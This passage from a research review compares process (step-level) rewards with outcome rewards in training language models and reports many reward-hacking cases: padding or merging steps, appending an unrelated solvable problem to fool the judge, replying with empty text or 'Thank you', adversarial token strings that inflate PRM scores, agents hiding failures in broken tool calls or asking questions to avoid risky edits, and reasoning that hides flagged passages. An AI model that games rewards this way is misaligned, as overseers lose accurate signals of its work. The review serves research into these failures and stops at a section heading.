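Suppose a policy has to add 16/64 and 1/2, and reaches the right answer, 3/4, in 80% of attempts. In one attempt it writes the three steps below. The success rates are invented, but they show how the labels can disagree:

| Step | Valid? | Success rate afterwards | Change | Label copied from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
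| 1. Over a common denominator, this is 32/128 + 64/128. | Yes | 70% | −10 points | Right |
| 2. Or cancel the 6s in 16/64, which leaves 1/4. | No | 95% | +25 points | Right |
| 3. 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. | Yes | 100% | +5 points | Right |

Step 1 is true but leads to larger numbers and more chances for error. Step 2 uses a false rule that happens to give the right value. Rewarding it could teach the policy to cancel digits, which wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Labeling steps by success therefore reinforces a bad habit here, while labeling them by validity discourages it.

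Real labels often mix the two ideas. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first step that was either false or impossible to recover from without undoing it. They then labelled every later step incorrect, which would include step 3 above. Lightman and colleagues instead left the steps after the first mistake unlabelled.

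Knowing the final answer can also bias a model that judges whether each step is valid. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that a model with access to the right answer tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached it and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. They got slightly better training labels by hiding the answer and taking a majority vote over 16 separate checks of each step.

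Labels based on success have another complication, which is whether to reward the success rate after a step or the change in it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that rewarding the change (the advantage) preserves the best policy, but rewarding the rate itself (the *Q*-value) may not. For example, suppose a policy picks one of two methods at random and then carries it out:

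| Method | Success rate after choosing it | Success rate after the best next step | Sum of rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | +0.25 |
| B | 10% | 100% | 1.1 | +0.65 |

Method B always works when done properly, but it usually fails because the policy gets the next step wrong. Adding up the success rates after each step therefore favours method A, while adding up the changes in success rate, starting from 35%, favours B. The changes sum to the final rate minus the starting rate, so low rates in between don't affect the total. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for the same reason.

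### Choosing an answer is different from training the policy

Developers can use a PRM to pick the best of several finished answers or to train the policy that writes them. Picking doesn't change the policy's weights, so only training can give the policy a new disposition.

Lightman and colleagues' well-known results all come from using reward models to choose among solutions. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their largest process reward model (PRM), which started from GPT-4, picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. In a more controlled comparison, they trained small reward models on identical solutions labeled by the large PRM. Reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

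They also tested the large PRM on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, which were too new to have been in the pretraining data. Choosing among 100 answers to each question, the PRM got 72.9% right. An outcome reward model got 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. On chemistry alone the figures were 80.0%, 68.9% and 71.7%. This is good evidence that a PRM trained on competition maths can be useful in nearby subjects, but they graded only the final answers and didn't change the policy.

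### The first comparison of answers and reasoning

Uesato and colleagues had already measured reasoning separately from final answers in 2022. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. For each of ten set-ups, people checked the steps in 200 solutions that had correct final answers. One model, for example, correctly calculated that someone used 12 face masks in two days, but wrote that there were "2 days in a day".

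The set-ups differed in training and in how they chose among 96 sampled answers:

| Training | Answer chosen by | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer rewards | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
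| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, training on human reasoning steps barely changed the number of wrong answers but nearly halved the faulty reasoning. No reward model helped choose the answers, so the difference is between the policies themselves. However, it came from imitating complete solutions rather than from rewarding steps.

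The last two rows are more relevant to PRMs, and less encouraging. Both set-ups used a PRM to choose answers, and adding PRM training didn't reduce faulty reasoning. When the policy wrote a single answer, PRM training cut wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, but final-answer rewards cut them almost as much, to 35.0%. Uesato and colleagues didn't report faulty reasoning for those single answers, so PRM training may have reduced it in a way that was hidden when a PRM chose the answers.

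Oddly, a reward model trained only on final answers also helped. Training against it reduced faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% (third and fourth rows). Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to such problems.

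The figures for reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only errors that both raters found, and 31.7% if it counted errors that either rater found.

Uesato and colleagues also tested their models on new problems, pre-algebra questions from the MATH dataset. Each model got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. The researchers did not check the reasoning on these problems, so the study can't show whether the better reasoning carried over.

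### PRMs outside mathematics

PRMs can have trouble even with harder mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing PRMs typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets, and did worse than language models simply prompted to critique each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* similarly concludes that many reward models, not only PRMs, become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changes, especially those that output a score without writing a critique.

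*VersaPRM* (2025) tested maths PRMs in other subjects and trained a new PRM on synthetic reasoning from many domains. The new PRM helped choose better answers in subjects well beyond maths. This suggests that part of what a maths PRM learns is specific to maths, but that training on more varied examples can make a PRM more general.

Other subjects may also need a different definition of a good step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that look up documents as they reason. A step can be logically sound but unsupported by the retrieved text, so the PRM checks both logic and support. Its scores then guide the policy's training. *BioPRM* (2026) checks laboratory protocols and separately judges each step, the type of error and the whole protocol.

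Labels can also come from software that checks formal proofs. *LeanPRM* uses the proof language Lean to label steps for a verifier that reads only ordinary language. It also describes earlier work that trained PRMs on formal reasoning and tested them on informal reasoning. With machine-checked labels, an invalid step isn't marked correct just because it happens to lead to the right answer, at least where someone can translate the step into a formal language.

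All of this concerns whether the grader generalizes. Even with a general grader, a policy could learn narrow habits if its training problems were all alike.

### Policies trained on PRM scores

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* finds the case for PRMs clearer in choosing answers than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and policies can exploit errors in the step scores. Two recent studies did get gains from training. Both started from Qwen2.5 models and averaged final-answer accuracy over several maths benchmarks:

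| Study | Policy | Outcome reward | PRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9% | 47.4% |

Rahman and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for step rewards than it appears. Their PRM generated a judgment of each step with an explanation, then a verdict on the whole solution. In the run that reached 47.4%, the reward was only that verdict, subject to a format check, so every token in a solution had the same advantage. The gain came from more careful judging, without any localized feedback. A version of the PRM that judged the steps without generating explanations reached 44.1%, almost the same as the outcome reward. Rahman and colleagues also list PRIME at 43.6%, though that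 figure comes from PRIME's own paper and a different training run.

Gadetsky and colleagues did use the step scores. Their method is based roughly on the lowest score in each solution, so one bad step limits the reward the other steps can receive. The gains came from the PRM trained without labels. When they trained the same kind of PRM on human step labels, the 7-billion-parameter maths policy learned to exploit it within 50 training iterations. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B comes from a checkpoint saved before a similar failure.

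The policies did improve on benchmarks other than the one that supplied their training problems. But neither set of accuracy figures shows whether the reasoning behind the right answers became more valid.

### Is outcome feedback really harder to learn from?

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the advantage of marking every step over marking only the final answer is at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, *H*. In their setting, a learner has a fixed set of solutions and knows each one's total reward, which is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner fits a step-reward model whose sums match the known totals, then uses it to fill in the hidden rewards.

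The obvious worry is that errors could cancel, with one step scored too high and the next too low. Totals alone can't rule this out, but the method doesn't need the true score of every step. It only needs the fitted scores to give each policy about the right average total, and Jia and colleagues bound that error:

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

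Here *J* is a policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}$ is its average under the fitted scores, *n* is the number of solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The important quantity is *C*, the coverage ratio:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{\text{how often the new policy takes action } a \text{ in state } s}{\text{how often the data contain action } a \text{ in state } s}$$

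A task might consist of 20 choices between two options, with a state that records only which choice comes next. If the choices in the data are random, each option appears half the time. A policy that always picks the right option uses it twice as often as the data do, so *C* is 2. The complete right sequence appears only about once in a million solutions, but the learner doesn't need to see it. Many different beginnings and endings pass through each state, so if one ending happened to cancel an error in scoring the beginnings, the error would show up with another ending.

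This breaks down for ordinary language models, because the state is the entire text so far. Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so the data can't be recombined. In the example, *C* rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to token-by-token DPO. Step rewards have the same problem, because their standard guarantees depend on the same ratio. The theorem still holds, but it gives little practical assurance about either kind of feedback.

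Even with good coverage, outcome labels may require more solutions than step labels. Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of solutions required grows with $H^4$ for outcome labels, where $H$ is the number of steps, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3$ for step labels. For 20 steps, that could mean roughly 20 times as many solutions.

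Learning without step labels can require far more solutions if the total isn't a sum. Suppose a solution earns 1 only when all 20 choices are right. Random data would then contain about one success in a million, and nearly every label would be an uninformative zero. A single solution with step labels would reveal the right option at every point. Ren and Xie proved that the number of solutions required without step labels can double with each extra step, even when *C* is at most 2.

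In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather their own data. They found an efficient method for learning from outcome rewards under a related coverage condition. But they also constructed a two-step task in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of features describing the task grows.

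These are worst cases, and a pretrained model that already solves a third of its problems doesn't have to find one success in a million. More important for the question of dispositions, the theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the same step rewards that a process label would reveal. But a check of the final answer includes no penalty for cancelling the 6s, so as long as that step kept giving correct answers, no amount of outcome data would teach the policy that it was invalid.

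### Do step rewards teach careful reasoning?

To support that claim, a study would have to train a policy on step rewards, give it new kinds of problem and check its reasoning there. The main studies each did only part of this:

| Study | Trained the policy on step scores? | Checked the reasoning? | Furthest test from the training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on familiar problems | Pre-algebra, final answers only |
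| Lightman and colleagues | No | No | New science and maths exams, final answers only |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Yes | No | Other maths benchmarks, final answers only |
| Rahman and colleagues | In the best run, only on the overall verdict | No | Other maths benchmarks, final answers only |

The claim is plausible but untested. A fair test would train two policies on the same maths problems, one with step rewards and one with outcome rewards, until their answers were equally accurate. People who didn't know which policy was which could then grade each step of their reasoning on chemistry or law problems. Neither policy should have a PRM choosing among its answers, or the test would partly measure the PRM.

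The difference may be larger outside mathematics. As Uesato and colleagues point out, bad reasoning in maths usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome rewards already favour good reasoning. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could get more reward by manipulating people, and a judge of individual actions could penalize the manipulation even when it worked. But that advantage depends on judging the actions themselves. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in agent tasks it is often unclear whether an action was correct, so PRMs have to estimate its quality from eventual outcomes. A PRM trained on such estimates would score successful manipulation highly.

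## How models exploit rewards given segment by segment

A step's score depends on where the step begins and ends, and the model being trained controls both because it writes the text. It can split one step into three, merge five into one, add steps that do nothing, or stop before the hard part. Any of these can be reward hacking, where the model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

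### What a step is worth

Suppose a PRM gives every sound step 0.9 and every flawed step 0.1. Developers have to combine these scores somehow, and each way of doing so favours a different kind of text:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same work spread over ten sound steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Five steps, one of them flawed | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
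| The same five, plus five steps of padding | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| One safe step, then nothing | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

If step scores are summed, doubling the number of steps doubles the reward. Averaging them removes that incentive when every step is sound, but padding still dilutes a mistake, raising the flawed solution's score from 0.74 to 0.82. Padding does not raise the minimum, but the minimum gives no credit for progress either, so one safe step scores as well as a complete solution.

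In practice, a model scores better by stopping early than by finishing, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, the minimum step score averages 0.82 over one step and 0.57 over five.

Potential-based shaping avoids these problems because its intermediate terms cancel, but correctness scores don't.

### Padded solutions and appended problems

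Rahman and colleagues saw several of these exploits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. One of their reward formulas combined the share of correct steps with the PRM's overall verdict:

$$r = [\text{valid format}] \times \left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)$$

Here *k* of the *n* steps are correct according to the PRM, and *y* is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to split simple operations into more and more steps. One problem asked for the number bases in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it correctly in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with separate steps for remarks such as one noting that 97 is also a number in base *b*. This formula produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

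The step term carries only 40% of the weight, but it can determine on its own which solutions training favours. The algorithm compares 16 solutions to the same problem, so if the PRM gives all 16 the same verdict, the verdict term cancels and only the share of correct steps distinguishes them.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Each of five correct steps earned 0.2, while a complete solution inside a single step marker earned 1, so the policy put its whole solution into one step.

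In the most damaging exploit, the policy failed a problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve, which led the judge to base its overall verdict on the second problem. In one response, it answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk, where the right answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and got the full reward of 1. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward from the process reward models (PRMs) reached its maximum, and accuracy on test problems fell to near zero. A reward model that judged only final answers also failed, though later, so step scores were not the cause.

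Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format check that required exactly one answer and no text after it. The check works because a program can recognize an extra answer. A rule that distinguishes a padding step from a useful one would be much harder to write.

### Minimum-based credit and early stopping

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the trouble with process reward models (PRMs) in maths training to adding up step scores. Its example is a real solution with three planning steps followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. The PRM scored the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 and the first wrong step −0.53. Crediting each step with its own score plus all later ones gives the first planning step +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, even though the solution failed. Policies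 trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step *w* has the lowest score of the *n* steps, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight:

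$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

When *T* is 0.1, a flawed step scored 0.1 gets 99.9% of the weight if the other four steps are sound and scored 0.9. In the example above, every step's credit becomes slightly negative, and the first wrong step's is the most negative.

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The following table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint from each run, including runs that combined PRM scores on every problem with checked final answers on a tenth of them:

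| Policy | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM only, minimum | PRM plus 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best with all three models. With the model that scored 53.3%, though, most of the combination's 5-point lead comes from one 40-question test, AMC 2023, where the combination got 33 right and training on checked answers alone got 24. Without that test, the lead is less than 1 point. With the other two models, it is still about 3.5 points.

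The minimum only delayed reward hacking. At step 270, the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and something similar happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The policy had learned to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even when it is the entire response.

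Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE with their own PRMs and found that how the model stopped early depended on how the PRM was trained. With a PRM trained on human step labels, Qwen2.5-7B began giving empty or nearly empty replies after about 30 iterations. With a PRM trained without labels, at about iteration 100 it began writing one correct step and then stopping. When asked for the values of *n* that satisfy |2*n* − 7| = 3, it split the problem into two cases, solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99.

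They then trained a third PRM by ordinary imitation, using labels generated by the PRM trained without human labels. The policy learned to write a complete solution as one long step. This still exploits the PRM by leaving it no intermediate steps to check, but it is far less harmful than an empty reply. The third PRM differed from the one trained on human labels only in its labels, which suggests that the kind of exploit depends mainly on patterns in the labels.

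Checking answers on 10% of the problems did not reliably help in these runs, and with one model the collapse came earlier. The example with a 10% chance of error per step shows how this can happen. Stopping after one step raises the average minimum by about 0.25. A policy that would otherwise solve 59% of problems loses an average of 0.59 of outcome reward on each checked problem by stopping, but only 0.06 per problem overall if a tenth are checked. Stopping would lower the total reward only if developers checked at least 42% of the problems. The share needed in practice depends on how highly the PRM scores a safe opening, which may be why 10% was enough for Cheng and colleagues.

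### Reward that rises while accuracy does not

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two widely used PRMs by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward:

| PRM | Score for the whole solution | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Last step's score | From about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
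| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Lowest step score | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

The second policy's sentence contained no mathematics, so it contained no errors. This is an extreme example of the behavior in the "one safe step" row of the first table.

These problems were far too hard for the policy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a score of 3–4% means solving about one. The policy had so little chance of solving problems that it could increase its reward only by exploiting the PRM. A stronger policy might take longer to start exploiting it, as in PURE's runs.

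Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the Skywork PRM's reward came from style. They had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Since accuracy hardly improved, the other 57% could come from features that rephrasing preserves, such as the number of steps or the use of impressive methods, rather than from better reasoning.

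In a separate test, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the PRMs' scores for flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The Qwen PRM resisted the attack, probably because adding text can't easily raise the lowest score in a solution. But the trained policy exploited this PRM fastest, by leaving out everything that might get a low score. A PRM can therefore withstand attacks that add text and still be a poor reward for a policy that can write less.

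### An agent that kept looking

Most of the exploits so far have been ways of laying out a solution, but work on video editing shows that rewarding individual turns can also change how an agent goes about its whole job. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and reserved six of the films for testing. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, putting them in order, setting where each clip starts and ends (a rough cut), and adding sound and transitions (a fine cut).

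The agent had up to 100 turns to inspect the footage, use its tools and deliver a file. An outcome reward scored the file, using automatic checks, judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro, or both. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times. It gave +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that made progress, 0 for routine operations, and −1 for errors or persistent repetition. The advantage for turn *t* of attempt *i* was

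$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the advantage from the outcome reward, $r_{i,t}$ is the turn's average score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of scores at the same turn across eight attempts at the task. Zhao and colleagues trained one model with λ at zero, so that only the outcome counted, and another with λ fixed at 0.5. For a third, they kept λ at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates and then faded it to zero by update 30:

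$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \quad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

They tested each model four times on 81 tasks from the six reserved films:

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process reward | Faded process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
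| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |

The process reward helped at first because it encouraged the agent to look at the footage and use its tools better. When its weight was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. By the end of training, the agent kept gathering evidence and often didn't deliver a file.

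This habit was general. An agent trained on outcomes alone averaged 32 turns to order shots and 38 to make a rough cut. An agent trained with the fixed process reward took about 85 turns on each, as many as a fine cut. It did this on films it had never seen and with no judge scoring its turns. Each reward applied to one turn, and many of those turns may well have deserved it, but together the rewards taught the agent to keep inspecting. This was a disposition by most of the usual tests, but training had included all four kinds of task, so nobody knows whether the agent would also have over-inspected in a different kind of task, such as coding.

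The judge's scoring rules may explain how this happened. A fresh look at the footage could earn +1, while saving a file counted as a routine operation and earned 0. Suppose that at turn 40, seven of eight attempts inspect something useful and the eighth saves its finished file. The mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the turn that saves the file gets a process term of −2.5, or about −1.2 after multiplying by λ. Unless that attempt's outcome is much better than the others', training discourages finishing. The repetition penalty did little to prevent this, because it applied only when the model ran the same command and got the same result three turns in a row.

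Fine cuts were the exception, improving even with the fixed weight. The untrained agent already took 87 turns on them, so it couldn't waste many more. Turn-by-turn feedback also had more to correct, since the judge rated 36% of the untrained agent's turns on fine cuts as harmful, compared with 9% to 12% on the other tasks. An outcome reward gives those harmful turns the same credit as the good turns in the same attempt.

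Fading out the process reward solved most of the problem and gave the best overall score, but 6.2% of attempts still ran out of budget, about 20 times the rate with outcome rewards alone. After 20 updates without any process reward, this agent still viewed about 50% more images than the agent trained only on outcomes. It also made better fine cuts, so some of this inspection was probably useful, and the outcome reward may have helped preserve it.

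Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, and another task might need different timing. They also trained each version only once, so the four tests per task measure variation between the agent's attempts, not between training runs.

In the same study, self-distillation produced the opposite habit, extreme brevity. When Zhao and colleagues gave a frozen teacher suggestions for each turn, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent's reasoning fell from 644 characters per turn to 59. It viewed no images in 35% of attempts, and its overall score dropped to 0.044. Giving the teacher reference answers instead left the score almost unchanged at 0.277. It isn't clear why the suggestions hurt performance so much, but advice about individual turns had again changed the agent's behaviour on every kind of task.

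### Uncertain edges and unscored text

Segment boundaries are also noisy when people mark spans by hand. Wu and colleagues had their reward models score whole clauses and sentences because their annotators seldom agreed on exact boundaries.

Fixed units reduce the noise, but they let the policy influence where each unit begins and ends. In that study, software split sentences into clauses at commas and semicolons, and each relevant clause earned +0.3. Rewriting "Oxygen comes second" as "Oxygen, by volume, comes second" would turn one clause into three, which could earn up to 0.9 for the same fact. The policy showed no sign of exploiting this, and its answers grew by only the equivalent of about five words. It might have added more commas with a longer training run or a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model.

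A policy can also move its mistakes into text that nobody scores. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases from Cursor's training of its coding agent on live user sessions. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the agent learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

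Discarded examples produce no update, so nothing directly rewarded the broken calls. Penalties on failed valid attempts likely shifted some probability from those attempts to broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Any mask that removes text from the loss carries the same risk if the policy can influence what gets removed.

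In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward. This exploit is harder to detect than a broken call because asking a question is often the right thing to do, so the problem shows up only in how often the agent asks.

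OpenAI reported a related problem in 2025: penalizing flagged passages in a model's reasoning can remove the passages while leaving the conduct they described.

### Penalties and outcome gates

A penalty for each step may discourage padding, but its size is hard to get right. Rahman and colleagues saw the number of steps grow or collapse in versions without one. If developers add up step scores and subtract 0.5 per step, a padding step scored at 0.9 still gains 0.4. If they subtract 1, even sound steps scored at 0.9 lose 0.1 each, and the policy does best by stopping immediately. A penalty of any size still adds no reward for finishing the solution, so developers have to provide that incentive another way.

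Outcome gating counts step scores only when the final result is right, so stopping after one safe step earns nothing. Rahman and colleagues tried a related rule, which rewards only the correct steps in accepted solutions and penalizes only the incorrect steps in rejected ones. This reached 44.0% on three maths tests, compared with 41.1% when every step received the same credit. However, the process reward model (PRM) was used both to accept or reject solutions and to judge their steps. In a version without step penalties, the PRM found few of the errors as solutions grew longer, so the rule had little to filter.

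A gate that uses checked answers would be harder to exploit, but it also limits what step scores can contribute. With a strict gate, a failed attempt gets no reward for its good steps, even though localized feedback has the most to add on failed attempts. A gate also can't stop a policy from padding correct solutions or using an invalid step that happens to give the right answer. And it only works where someone can check the result, which excludes many of the tasks for which developers want step rewards.

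Checking the final answer does not always prevent bad text. In one run, Cheng and colleagues combined checked answers with double-strength process rewards, and the policy began writing long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

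## Whole-response rewards and varied training data as a comparison

Some of the broadest behaviour changes researchers have measured came from training that never marked parts of a response. Localized feedback therefore isn't necessary for teaching a general disposition, and other features of the training must affect how far a change spreads. Those features may also explain some of the results from experiments with marked spans.

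### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of the training data

OpenAI published the largest relevant experiment in June 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model combined traits with domains to write realistic conversations, for example about withdrawing from a medication or installing a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good response should do and avoid, but no separate scores for words or sentences.

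They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data, while the other model's data included 5% trait conversations. Further runs changed which conversations made up the 5%, or what the reward measured:

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Tested on | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
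| All twelve domains | Beneficial traits | 53 independent evaluations | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
| No health or science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health | Gains similar to the first run's |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average across all 19 |
| All twelve domains | General helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gain on any |

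In the first run, 30 of the 53 differences were statistically significant improvements and three were significant declines. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on code tests and harmful advice, among other things, and used their own formats and graders.

The health-only run comes close to the "new kinds of task" test. Its added conversations were all about health, yet it scored 0.400 for not cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, compared with the baseline's 0.136. The run in the last row used the same conversations as the first run, and it shows that practice with difficult conversations didn't produce the broad gains unless the reward favoured the traits.

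### How much of the gain was refusal?

The trained model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat. To check whether the extra refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only where neither had refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

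However, seven of those 20 tests measured the same traits that the training had rewarded. Without them, the average gain is about 0.06. The gain is 0.218 for the impossible coding tasks but almost exactly zero for scheming and for deception in the model's reasoning. Much of any improvement on those last two tests may therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse. This readiness is also a disposition, and sometimes the right one, but it differs from answering more honestly.

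The study's error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs. The trained model also scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with the baseline's 23.4%. Traits like careful planning may help with software too. But two runs might also differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the traits, in which case some of the smaller alignment gains could be due to chance.

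The new behaviour was fairly hard to undo. Jagadeesh and colleagues added a prompt telling each model to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged good advice. The trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the researchers compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so standard training might have given the same protection.

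### An open replication

OpenAI didn't release its training data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in December 2026 with open models and their own synthetic conversations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step and no localized feedback.

The main results held up for GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on the traits in domains left out of training, did better on separate alignment benchmarks, and became more resistant to harmful persona prompts. The results were much weaker for two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their conversations weren't good enough to improve these models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

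Limited room for improvement would weaken training, because GRPO makes no update when all 16 responses are equally good. Training also can't spread a trait that never appears. Soubki and colleagues trained a small simulated policy in which a trait that no action displayed stayed at zero, while traits that accompanied reward spread as expected.

The same reward can therefore change one model broadly and another very little. This also complicates comparisons between studies of localized feedback, since most of them used different models.

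### Narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly

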